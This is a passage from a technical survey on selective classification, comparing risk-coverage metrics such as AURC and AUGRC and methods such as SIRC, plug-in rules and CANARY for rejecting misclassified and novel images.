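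For right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy and the AUROC for failure against correct:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ · (1 − accuracy)².

In the combined problem, "accuracy" has to mean the share of correct predictions among all inputs, 0.6 in the example, because a novel input is always a failure. The second term is what remains with a perfect ranking. AUGRC lies between 0 and ½, and it is the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first is a failure and has the higher confidence. (Traub and colleagues describe the event for either of the two inputs, which is twice as likely.)

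With the example's figures, the formula gives 0.25 · 0.6 · 0.4 + ½ · 0.4² = 0.140, while the mean of the column is 0.160. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, explains that the formula joins the points of the curve with straight lines, while the mean treats the curve as a staircase. The mean is higher by the failure rate divided by 2n, here 0.4/20 = 0.02. With 10,000 inputs the difference would be only 0.00002, but Kuboyama notes that the choice of method can still change which of two classifiers ranks higher.

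To test whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets with the existing FD-Shifts benchmark. The top three scores changed on five of the six datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC. They repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set, and the order under each measure was stable enough that chance is unlikely to explain the change. Part of the change could come from tuning, because they also used each measure to choose the training settings of the methods it ranked. But the DeepGamblers score on CIFAR-10 moved from eighth place to third even when the settings were the same for both measures.

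These six test sets contain only familiar inputs, so the main result is about misclassification. When the paper adds novel images, the rankings also change, though often by only a place or two. The difference between the measures could matter more for a method that gives very high confidence to some novel inputs, such as the fox that resembles a dog. Such a failure raises AURC far more than one in the middle of the ranking. That may be appropriate for a system that will answer only its most confident few per cent, but it makes a general comparison depend on a handful of images.

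### What later papers accept and dispute

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) cites Traub and colleagues but still uses excess AURC to rank detectors of malicious Android apps. Its results also show that a good score on any area measure, which averages over all thresholds, does not guarantee good results at the one threshold in use. DeepDrebin had the best excess AURC, but when it rejected its least confident cases under a fixed monthly quota, its F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was 7.4 points lower on the apps it kept than on all apps.

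In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that both areas usually treat all errors as equally bad, even though a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer to an algebra exercise. They credit Traub and colleagues with a partial solution, since AUGRC allows other error functions, but point out that its tests did not use errors with realistic consequences. In their measure, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer to question i scores −L_i, and an unnecessary refusal scores −C. A model should then answer if its probability of being right is at least (L_i − C)/(1 + L_i). With C = 2, this threshold is 0.5 when L_i = 5 and 0.86 when L_i = 20.

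Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which the models should refuse. Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 had almost the same accuracy on the answerable half, 60.6% and 60.5%, but scored 0.820 and 0.748 on the new measure, where 1 is best. Unequal penalties for errors explain only part of this gap, because Gemini also refused more of the questions it should have refused, 90% against 82%. Other language models set the penalties by judging which failures would be worse, with human checks on a sample. For a classifier with novel inputs, the simpler version of this idea is the weight β, which can penalize the two kinds of failure differently but can't distinguish a harmless novel input from a dangerous one.

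### Estimating the area from a finite test set

The heavy weight on confident failures also makes AURC hard to estimate. An input's rank in the test set is only an estimate of its rank among all possible inputs, and Zhou and colleagues calculated the resulting error in the weights. For 1,000 inputs, their formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.001 for the weight in the middle of the ranking and about 1.6 for the weight at the top, which is the largest.

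They show that the usual estimate of AURC is biased in general but approaches the true value as n grows, with an error that shrinks like √(ln n / n), only slightly slower than the 1/√n of an ordinary average. In their experiments on images and product reviews, they split the test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs, and the estimates converged as the batches grew. So the AURC from a test set of thousands is a sound estimate of a well-defined quantity. This resolves the statistical doubt but doesn't address Traub and colleagues' objection to the quantity itself.

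Small differences in the calculation add to the uncertainty. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines from a coverage of 1/n to 1 and divides the area under them by the width of that interval. For the ten photographs this gives 0.243 instead of 0.239, and 0.219 without the division. According to the same paper, pooling the predictions of five separately trained models can give an appreciably different AURC from averaging their five values, because the models' confidences are not on the same scale. When several inputs have the same confidence, ShiftGuard averages over all their possible orders, so the order of the files does not affect the result.

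Papers do not always state such choices. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a 2026 reproduction, calculates AURC both over all coverages and only up to 73.7% coverage, because the original study did not make clear which range it used. Some of the original figures matched one range and some matched the other.

Comparing classifiers by AUGRC also takes more labels than comparing them by accuracy. Two classifiers that make identical predictions have the same accuracy whatever the true labels are, but if their confidence rankings differ, which one has the better AUGRC depends on the labels. Kuboyama compared models on nine datasets under 108 conditions. Labels for the inputs on which the models disagreed settled every comparison of accuracy but none of AUGRC. Even with hindsight about which labels to check, determining the winner by AUGRC took 56–57% of them on average. Making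 an exact choice of confidence score for a pretrained image classifier took 68–91% of 10,000 labels.

### Measures based on the recall of correct predictions

Xia and Bouganis mainly use measures that replace coverage with recall, the share of correct predictions that the system accepts. One is the area under the curve of selective risk against recall. In the example, the risks as each of the six correctly classified photos is accepted are 0, 0, 0.25, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.164. Another measure is the risk at 95% recall, where the system may reject at most one correct prediction in twenty. With only six correct predictions, it must accept all six, so the threshold comes after rank 8 and the risk is 0.25. A designer can find this threshold using only labelled familiar data.

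They also calculate two AUROCs, one comparing correct predictions with misclassified inputs and the other comparing them with novel inputs, with correct predictions on the "accept" side in both. In the example, these are 0.83 and 0.67. The AUROC for all failures, 0.75, is their average weighted by the numbers of misclassified and novel inputs, which are equal here. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of a failure group that is accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. In the example, it is one half for each group.

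Xia and Bouganis stress that these measures can fairly compare only scores on the same classifier. Recall is relative to the number of correct predictions, so a classifier isn't penalized for making fewer of them. Their extreme case is a classifier that gets only one input right and gives it the highest confidence. With ten inputs, it would have a perfect AUROC of 1 and a perfect risk-recall area of 0, but an AURC of 0.707.

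A less extreme change has the same effect. Suppose a second classifier gives the ten photos the same confidences but also mislabels the one at rank 8. AUROC for failure against correct rises from 0.75 to 0.84 and the risk-recall area improves from 0.164 to 0.147, because the new error is low in the ranking, where errors should be. Excess AURC also improves, from 0.126 to 0.095. AURC and AUGRC correctly get worse, from 0.239 to 0.272 and from 0.160 to 0.190 respectively. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) likewise warns that a better AUROC need not mean better accuracy across coverages.

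This matters because many methods change the classifier. Training with an extra output or switching off units at test time changes the predicted labels as well as the confidences, so Traub and colleagues want a measure that includes accuracy. Xia and Bouganis avoid the issue by keeping the classifier fixed and changing only the score. Both choices suit their experiments, but a study that retrains its networks should report accuracy alongside AUROC.

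### The test mixture inside every number

Even a measure that compares classifiers fairly depends on the share of novel inputs in the test set, π, and on the weight β. The next table compares two scores on the same classifier. Score A gives the ranking above, C C N C C M C C M N. Score B swaps the misclassified and novel photos, giving C C M C C N C C N M. In the last row, each novel photo appears four times, which raises π from 20% to 50%.

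| Share of novel inputs | β | AURC of score A | AURC of score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.099 | 0.139 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.139 | 0.099 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.200 |

When 20% of the photos are novel and both failures have equal weight, the scores tie. Score A is better if misclassified photos weigh more, and score B is better if novel photos weigh more or become more common. The AURC of score A almost doubles between the first and last rows, although the classifier and all confidences stay the same. The value in the first row is half of the 0.239 above because β = 0.5 counts each failure as one half. As the theory implies, a benchmark with one mixture favours scores that happen to suit that mixture.

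In published tests, the mix of familiar and novel inputs often depends mostly on the sizes of the available datasets. In the results of Traub and colleagues, softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 network has an AUGRC of 0.005 on familiar images, 0.166 with CIFAR-100 as the novel images and 0.291 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A network trained on SVHN and tested with CIFAR-10 as the novel images has an AUGRC of 0.049. The standard test sets contain about 26,000 images for SVHN and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. If the benchmark combines them in full, 72% of the inputs are novel when SVHN is the novel set and 28% when CIFAR-10 is. Even a perfect ranking would then have an AUGRC of about 0.27 with SVHN as the novel set, so most of the sixfold gap comes from the mix of inputs rather than the difficulty of spotting house numbers.

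Papers also define coverage differently, and some count only familiar inputs. In the example, accepting nine inputs gives a coverage of 90% over all inputs but 100% over the familiar ones. Systems with two thresholds need their own measure, so Li and colleagues generalise AURC in a way that gives the usual value when one threshold is fixed. Two papers' AURC values are therefore comparable only if the test inputs, the mixture, the weights and the method of calculation are all the same, which is rare.

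The separate AUROCs for misclassified and novel inputs do not depend on π or β, though they still depend on which novel inputs the tester picked. A paper can also publish the shares of correct, misclassified and novel inputs that the system accepts at each threshold, here c, m and v. With the classifier's error rate e on familiar inputs, any reader can then calculate the selective risk for another mixture:

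R = [β(1 − π) · e · m + (1 − β)π · v] / [(1 − π)((1 − e) · c + e · m) + π · v].

For score A after eight acceptances, e = 0.25, c = 1, m = 0.5 and v = 0.5. If each failure again counts as 1, the selective risk is 0.15 when 2% of inputs are novel, 0.25 when 20% are, and 0.45 when 50% are.

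## Experiments on a fixed classifier: combining softmax confidence with novelty signals

To compare confidence scores fairly, Xia and Bouganis kept each trained network fixed and changed only the score. The labels, accuracy and test images stayed the same, so any difference in the results comes from the score. When a paper changes both the training and the score, their effects are hard to separate, since one can help or hinder the other.

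Their familiar data came from ImageNet-200, which contains photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2) five times each and averaged the results. ResNet-50 mislabelled 19% of the familiar test images. The novel images came from nine sets, including other ImageNet classes similar to those 200, nature photographs from iNaturalist, textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise.

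### How Energy wins at novelty detection

Softmax confidence ignores the overall level of the logits, and many novelty scores use it. The Energy score is

Energy = log(exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_K)),

where higher means more familiar. The four photographs from the start of the report show how it differs from softmax confidence.

| Photograph | Logits (dog, cat, rabbit) | Label | Softmax confidence | Energy |
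|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 6, 2, 0 | dog | 0.98 | 6.02 |
| Ambiguous dog | 2, 2.2, 0 | cat | 0.52 | 2.86 |
| Blurred dog | 2.5, 1, 0 | dog | 0.77 | 2.77 |
| Car | −1, −3.5, −5 | dog | 0.91 | −0.90 |

Energy correctly ranks the car last, but it also ranks the ambiguous dog, which the classifier mislabels as a cat, above the correctly labeled blurred dog. If the blurred dog counts as familiar, the AUROC for novelty detection rises from 33% with softmax confidence to 100% with Energy. In the combined problem, both scores have an AUROC of 75% because each ranks one pair in the wrong order.

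The ambiguous dog's high Energy follows from the formula. Taking the logarithm of the softmax confidence and rearranging gives

Energy = largest logit − log(softmax confidence).

Among photos with the same largest logit, those with lower confidence have higher Energy. A large second logit raises Energy just as a large first logit does, although it makes an error more likely.

Xia and Bouganis found the same effect with ResNet-50 and the iNaturalist images. Energy separated novel images from familiar ones better than softmax confidence did. But it was no better at separating novel images from correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 94.1% against 94.2% for softmax confidence. Its overall advantage came from giving misclassified images scores closer to those of correctly classified images and further from those of novel images.

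### Scores from the features

Other novelty signals come from the feature vector z, which the final layer uses to compute the logits. The feature norm is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and it tends to be smaller for novel inputs. Another signal is the residual. Most of the variation among training features lies in a limited number of directions, and the residual is the length of the part of z outside them. A large residual suggests a novel input, so researchers use its negative as a confidence score.

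Two published scores combine such a signal with the classifier's output. ViM adds the negative residual to Energy, and GradNorm multiplies the feature norm by a term based on the softmax probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50, with correct predictions as the cases to accept in every column. The last column averages the other two, weighted for a test with equal numbers of novel and familiar images.

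| Score | Misclassified against correct | Novel against correct, mean of nine sets | All failures against correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 | 90.5 |
| Feature norm | 48.1 | 78.2 | 73.4 |
| Negative residual | 47.6 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| GradNorm | 60.2 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 92.3 | 90.5 |

The feature norm and the residual are no better than chance at finding misclassified images. Neither depends on how the final layer divides the features among the classes, so a photo halfway between "dog" and "cat" can have ordinary values of both. Energy and ViM are slightly better than softmax confidence on novel images but eight to ten points worse on misclassified ones, which leaves them slightly behind overall.

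The results also differed widely between the novel sets, which the averages don't show. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, ViM accepted 0.3% of the noise images and softmax confidence accepted 57%. Of the images from ImageNet classes similar to the familiar ones, ViM accepted 80% and softmax confidence accepted 60%. A designer who tested only on noise would choose ViM and could get a worse system than the baseline.

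### Sums, products and SIRC

Softmax confidence finds misclassified inputs and feature signals can find some novel ones, so the obvious step is to combine them. How they are combined determines which inputs the system accepts. In the following example, which uses invented figures, familiar photos have a mean feature norm of 20 with a standard deviation of 2.

ViM's method adds the softmax confidence to a weighted feature norm. With a weight of 0.05, a correctly labelled cat with a confidence of 0.90 and a norm of 18 scores 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. A half-hidden rabbit with a confidence of 0.55 and a norm of 26 scores 0.55 + 1.30 = 1.85, so the system rejects the cat first. The boundary of the accepted region is a straight line when confidence is plotted against norm, and a high norm can make up for low confidence anywhere along it. A smaller weight reduces this problem but makes the norm less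 useful against novel inputs.

GradNorm's method multiplies confidence by the norm, which gives the accepted region a curved boundary. Among confident predictions, the ranking depends mostly on the norm, because confidences of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 4% while the norms of familiar inputs typically vary by 10%. The ranking also depends on where the norm's scale starts. A plush toy dog with a confidence of 0.98 and a norm of 10 scores 9.8, below a rabbit with a confidence of 0.55 and a norm of 20, which scores 11. If every norm were 100 higher, the norms would contain the same information, but the toy would score 107.8 and the rabbit 66.

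Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) to use the novelty signal only when it is unusually low. With s₁ for the softmax-based score, s_max for its highest possible value and s₂ for the novelty signal, the combined score is

C = −(s_max − s₁) · (1 + exp(−b(s₂ − a))).

For softmax confidence, s_max is 1, so the first bracket is the estimated probability of a wrong label. The second bracket is a multiplier that is always above 1 and grows as the novelty signal falls.

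Xia and Bouganis compute the constants a and b from familiar data alone. They set a to the mean of s₂ minus three standard deviations, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. (This a is unrelated to the minimum acceptance rate in the theory.) The multiplier is then 1.05 for an input with an average signal, 2 at three standard deviations below the mean, and 8.4 at five below. With the invented norms, a = 14 and b = 0.5.

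| Photograph | Softmax confidence | Feature norm | Multiplier | SIRC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in good light | 0.95 | 21 | 1.03 | −0.05 |
| Car | 0.91 | 19 | 1.08 | −0.10 |
| Plush toy dog | 0.98 | 10 | 8.39 | −0.17 |
| Rabbit half hidden in grass | 0.55 | 20 | 1.05 | −0.47 |

Softmax confidence alone would rank the toy first. SIRC ranks it below the cat and the car, and a threshold of −0.15 rejects both the toy and the rabbit. The car passes because its norm is ordinary, and the signal therefore barely changes its score.

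At this threshold, the system requires a confidence of about 0.85 when the norm is high, 0.925 when it is 14 and 0.98 when it is 10. The boundary is therefore nearly vertical for ordinary norms, where only confidence matters, and bends towards a confidence of 1 as the norm falls. Rescaling the signal or adding a constant to it has no effect, because a and b change to compensate.

### What SIRC gains

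On ResNet-50, SIRC with softmax confidence and the residual raised the mean AUROC for separating novel images from correctly classified ones from 91.0% to 92.6%. Using the feature norm instead of the residual raised it to 91.5%. The AUROC for separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones fell by less than 0.2 points on all three architectures. In a test with equal numbers of novel and familiar images, the AUROC for all failures works out to about 92.2% with the residual, versus 90.9% for softmax confidence alone.

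The gain from the residual varies widely between novel sets. This table shows the AUROC for separating novel images from correctly classified ones on five of the nine sets.

| Novel images | Softmax confidence | Negative residual | SIRC with residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes similar to ImageNet-200 | 85.6 | 44.3 | 85.5 | 78.9 |
| iNaturalist | 94.2 | 40.1 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| Colonoscopy | 95.8 | 38.1 | 95.5 | 94.4 |
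| Textures | 92.9 | 82.8 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Noise | 89.3 | 91.3 | 98.2 | 99.8 |

Textures and noise account for about 85% of the mean gain. SIRC scored lower than softmax confidence on three of the nine sets, by at most 0.23 points. On all three, the residual alone was worse than chance. When novel inputs have ordinary or small residuals, the multiplier stays close to 1, so the ranking stays close to that of softmax confidence.

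ViM has no such protection against a misleading residual. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, it accepted 45% of the colonoscopy images, compared with 14% for Energy alone, so adding the residual roughly tripled the failures. Instead of the largest softmax probability, SIRC can also use the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. On the same images, adding the residual to entropy raised the accepted share by only 0.6 points, from 17.6% to 18.1% (the difference was calculated before rounding).

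SIRC helps where the novelty signal is informative and does little harm elsewhere, at least on these networks, but most of its benefit comes from inputs that look very unlike photographs of ordinary objects.

### The optimal rule with estimated inputs

According to the theory, the best score is a weighted sum of r(x) and g(x), and SIRC does not have that form. Narasimhan and colleagues tested the sum directly. Their black-box plug-in rule takes any existing estimate p(x) of the probability that the label is right and any novelty score q(x), which stands in for p_in(x)/p_out(x), the inverse of g(x). The system rejects x when

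(1 − c_in − c_out) · p(x) − c_out / q(x) < 1 − 2c_in − c_out.

This is a rearrangement of the optimal rule, with the true quantities replaced by estimates.

The rule has a guaranteed bound on how far its loss can exceed the optimum. The bound depends on two errors, one in the class probabilities and one in the estimate of p_in/(p_in + p_out), and it shrinks to zero if both errors do. The bound is loose when the novelty score is a poor estimate.

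For the main test, Narasimhan and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-101 and all of the ImageNet classes. Half of the test inputs were novel, and the penalty for accepting a novel input was three times the penalty for a wrong label. The results are AURCs, so lower is better.

| Novel images | Softmax confidence | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
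| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Texture | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |
| Mean | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.208 | 0.273 |

With the residual, the plug-in rule beats SIRC on five sets and loses on three, where it is also worse than softmax confidence. The plug-in rule and SIRC have nearly equal means. With the feature norm, the plug-in rule is worse than softmax confidence on all eight sets, while SIRC has a mean of 0.232, about the same as softmax confidence.

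Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the weak results on the last three sets to novelty scores that detect few of those images. A correct formula can perform worse than a less correct one when both use a poor estimate of g(x).

### Why SIRC tolerates a bad signal

A comparison of the two formulas explains much of the pattern. Suppose that the novelty signal s₂ follows a bell curve for familiar inputs and another of the same width, centred lower, for novel ones. If g(x) depends only on this signal, it is exactly an exponential function of s₂. For familiar norms centred on 20, novel norms centred on 12 and a standard deviation of 2 for both, g = exp(−2(s₂ − 16)). SIRC contains an exponential of the same kind. With r for one minus the softmax confidence, the quantities to compare with a threshold are

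optimal rule: r + μ · g
SIRC: r + r · exp(−b(s₂ − a)).

The difference is that SIRC multiplies its novelty term by r, whereas the optimal rule gives it a constant weight μ.

This limits the harm from a bad signal. Suppose a photo of a cat in good light has r = 0.05 and a true g of 0.1, and the user rejects inputs when r + 0.6 · g exceeds 0.4. With the true g, the sum is 0.11 and the system accepts the photo. If g is estimated as 0.7 instead, the sum is 0.47 and the system rejects a correctly labeled photo. In SIRC, an error of 0.6 in the exponential would change the score by only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, because the network is confident.

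For the same reason, SIRC can miss a novel input that the network labels with near certainty. If the plush toy had a confidence of 0.999, its SIRC score would be −0.008 even with a norm of 10, and it would rank above the cat. The optimal rule can reject such a photo however high its confidence. SIRC thus benefits less from a good signal but is also harmed less by a bad one, which is consistent with its smaller gains and losses in the table.

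Another problem with the plug-in rule is that it depends on the signal's scale. Multiplying all feature norms by ten leaves their order unchanged, but if the rule uses them directly as estimates of p_in/p_out, every implied g(x) is divided by ten. A norm of 20 would imply that a photo is twenty times as common among familiar inputs as among novel ones, but nothing in the definition of the norm supports this.

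How well a signal works also depends on the network. On a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, the plug-in rule with the feature norm beat both softmax confidence and SIRC on every novel set. In one experiment with house numbers from SVHN as the novel images, the AURCs were 0.223 for the plug-in rule, 0.295 for SIRC with the same norm and 0.318 for softmax confidence. The residual again failed on textures, with an AURC of 0.461 against 0.350 for softmax confidence. The feature norm was thus the better choice on CIFAR-100 but harmful on ImageNet, and a designer could not have foreseen this from familiar data alone.

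### A better estimate of wrong labels

The other half of the rule, r(x), can also improve without new training. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that softmax confidence and entropy ignore which classes share the probability. The probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for dog, cat and rabbit have the same confidence and entropy as (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). But if the classifier often confuses dogs with cats and rarely with rabbits, the first prediction is more likely to be wrong.

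Their score, REL-U, sums p_i · p_j · d_ij over all pairs of classes. The weights d_ij come from a sample of correct and incorrect predictions. A weight is high if the two classes share probability more often when the classifier is wrong than when it is right. With a weight of 1 for dog and cat and 0.2 for the other pairs, the uncertainty is 0.44 for the first prediction above and 0.20 for the second.

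On a DenseNet-121 trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence accepted 32.7% of misclassified images at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones. REL-U accepted 18.3%, and Doctor, which gives all pairs of classes the same weight, accepted 21.5%. On CIFAR-100, REL-U and Doctor tied at 41.5%, so REL-U's learned weights did not always help. REL-U needs hundreds or a few thousand labelled predictions. It uses only the softmax output, so a photo of a fox gets the same score as a photo of a dog with the same probabilities. REL-U could therefore replace softmax confidence in a combined score, but not the novelty signal.

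### Several signals and signals for each class

In *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, Xia and Bouganis (2024) added a third signal, the distance from an input's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among those of familiar inputs, after scaling all vectors to the same length. They found that none of the three signals improved SIRC on every novel set and that different signals suited different sets, so they extended the method to SIRC+, which combines several signals with one softmax-based score. They reported larger and more consistent gains than with a single signal.

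The extension fits the form of SIRC well. Taking logarithms turns its product into a sum,

−log(s_max − s₁) − log(1 + exp(−b(s₂ − a))),

in which the last term is close to zero unless the signal is unusually low. More signals still do not guarantee that one of them will react to the next kind of novel input.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (October 2026), Shin and Kim asked which signals add anything to softmax confidence. Confidence is a single number computed from many features. ViT-B/16, an image network, has 768 features, and small changes to these features leave the confidence almost unchanged in all but one direction. The other 767 directions could therefore contain useful information that confidence misses, but this doesn't show that they do.

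The experiments varied three design choices: the part of the feature space to measure, the kind of distance, and whether to compare an input with all training images or only those of its predicted class. Used alone, scores that compared within the predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 points higher than scores that compared with all training images. After combination with softmax confidence, this advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because confidence already contained most of the same information about the classes.

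Comparison within the class still mattered on difficult natural images, where a comparison with all classes could make the combined score worse. Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

1. Take the features of the correctly classified training images and remove the 512 directions with the most variation, which leaves the residual as a vector instead of a single length.
2. For a new input, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one in the predicted class.
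3. Convert this distance and the softmax confidence into ranks relative to correctly classified validation images, so that both lie between 0 and 1.
4. Add the logarithms of the two ranks, with a weight chosen on familiar validation data.

The weight on confidence ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so the residual makes only a small correction. CANARY matched or improved on the excess AURC of softmax confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test set, covering five networks. SIRC with the residual did so in 289. CANARY's largest loss of AUROC was 0.02 points, and SIRC's was 3.9.

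CANARY improved modestly on softmax confidence, raising mean AUROC over the shifted sets from 85.4% to 85.5% on ViT-B/16 and from 83.2% to 84.1% on EfficientNet-B4. Shin and Kim found that gains were larger on networks whose softmax confidence ranked familiar inputs poorly. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.42 and 0.08 points.

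The results also weaken the claim that SIRC does little harm. On ViT-B/16, its mean AUROC was 84.7% with the residual and 83.6% with the feature norm, both lower than for softmax confidence. This is probably because the tests contain shifted inputs of known classes. For example, SIRC may lower the score of a correctly labeled sketch of a dog because the sketch has an unusual residual.

This evidence is incomplete for the combined problem. The tests measure how well CANARY finds wrong labels on shifted inputs, but they include no unseen classes, so whether it can reject a car or a fox remains open. Shin and Kim also acknowledge that it cannot detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class. For example, the features of a dog photographed from behind may all resemble a cat's, and its residual will then look normal for a cat.

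### Does a prediction survive small changes?

A different kind of signal is whether the predicted label changes when the input is altered slightly. Kalita and Singh tested this signal in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026). They applied six mild changes to each image: a small rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two numbers, the share of changes that leave the label intact and one minus the mean change in confidence.

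On unaltered familiar images, the score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting misclassifications in every family of networks. For four pretrained convolutional networks on four datasets, its mean AUROC was 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for softmax confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

They also proved an inequality that explains the result. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits. A change to the image can flip the label only if it lowers the winning logit and raises a rival by enough, in total, to close the margin. This requires

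margin ≤ √2 · (length of the change in the logits).

The clear dog's margin is 4, so no change in the logits shorter than 2.83 can flip its label. For the ambiguous dog, with a margin of 0.2, a change of 0.14 may be enough. The margin is already part of the classifier's output, so consistency can add information only if the logits of wrong predictions move more than those of correct predictions with the same margin. In the experiments, within groups of similar margin, the size of the movement separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely above chance.

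Consistency did not generally help with novel inputs either. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating house numbers from familiar images was 84.1% for consistency and 89.0% for softmax confidence. With CIFAR-100 as the novel images, the figures were 84.4% and 85.3%. A variant that used only the noise test scored higher than softmax confidence on house numbers, at 91.0%, but lower on CIFAR-100. Kalita and Singh had not predicted the improvement on house numbers.

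Averaging was more useful than checking for agreement. The mean confidence over flipped and slightly moved copies of an image detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 92.0% for the original confidence. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging gives a better estimate of the class probabilities, while agreement mostly repeats the margin with added noise.

The exceptions were inputs that made the confidence unreliable. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where the networks were far too confident, consistency beat the margin by 5 to 11 points. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But a designer would need labelled examples of similar noise to use this well. When Kalita and Singh fitted a combination of confidence and consistency on clean images only, the gain on noisy images fell to 0.9 points.

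Consistency also helped detect images that an attacker had altered to produce confident wrong labels. At the smallest attack strength tested, it separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 83%. Softmax confidence scored 37%, worse than chance, because the attack made the network more confident. An attacker who knew about the test could avoid detection by also making the wrong label stable, but at the next strength only 6% of such attacks changed the label, compared with 98% of ordinary ones.

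## Experiments with two thresholds in place of one combined score

SIRC and the plug-in rule merge a confidence score and a novelty signal into one number before comparing it with a threshold. Li and colleagues instead give each its own threshold and accept a label only if both thresholds are reached. They argue that a system using a single number can hardly accept the correct labels while rejecting both misclassified and novel inputs. With thresholds of 14 for the feature norm and 0.8 for softmax confidence, the pet system rejects the plush toy dog because its norm is 10 and the half-hidden rabbit because its confidence is 0.55.

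### DS-F1 and DS-AURC

To score a pair of thresholds, Li and colleagues extend two common measures, with "DS" for "double scoring". The first builds on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled. Recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. Together they give

F1 = 2 · (accepted correct predictions) / (accepted inputs + familiar inputs).

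DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches. Accepting a misclassified or novel input adds one to the denominator, so both kinds of failure count equally. Even perfect rejection can't reach 100%, because misclassified inputs are still counted among the familiar inputs. For a network with 77.3% accuracy, the highest possible DS-F1 is 87.2%.

DS-AURC is the area under a risk-coverage curve in which coverage counts only familiar inputs, so a system can reject every novel input and still have 100% coverage. Any novel inputs that it accepts count as failures in the selective risk. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

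The ten photographs from the section on measurement, in the order C C N C C M C C M N, show the effect of a second threshold. With one threshold, the best cut comes after rank 8 and gives an F1 of 12/(8 + 8) = 75%. Suppose a novelty signal is low for the novel photo at rank 3 and equally high for the other nine. A second threshold on this signal removes that photo and raises F1 to 12/(7 + 8) = 80%. The mean of the lowest risks at the eight coverage levels falls from 0.207 to 0.095. The 0.207 differs from the earlier AURC of 0.239 because coverage here excludes novel inputs.

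### Thresholds chosen on the test set

The search tries a grid of threshold pairs on the evaluation set itself, using its labels and the knowledge of which inputs are novel. It keeps the pair with the highest F1, or the pair with the lowest risk within each small interval of coverage.

A single threshold is a special case of a pair, because the other threshold can be set so low that every input passes. The best result over all pairs therefore cannot be worse than the best result with one threshold. Li and colleagues prove this and present it as a guarantee that double scoring never makes an evaluation worse. It also means that no experiment scored by its best pair could have counted against two thresholds, even if the second score were random. Only the size of the gain over the better of the two scores alone is informative.

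Some of the reported gain comes from how the area is calculated. When softmax confidence serves as both scores, any set of inputs that the two thresholds accept could also be accepted with one. The area still falls from 0.2026 to 0.2024 in one test and from 0.3681 to 0.3676 in another, probably because DS-AURC keeps the lowest risk in each interval. Gains of that size are therefore not evidence that a second score helps.

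### Novel inputs near to and far from the training data

The main experiments use OpenOOD, a benchmark for novelty detection that divides novel datasets into "near" and "far" by how closely they resemble the training data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times and averaged the results. The near sets were CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets were handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. For ImageNet, they used DeiT-B, an image transformer, with two near and three far sets.

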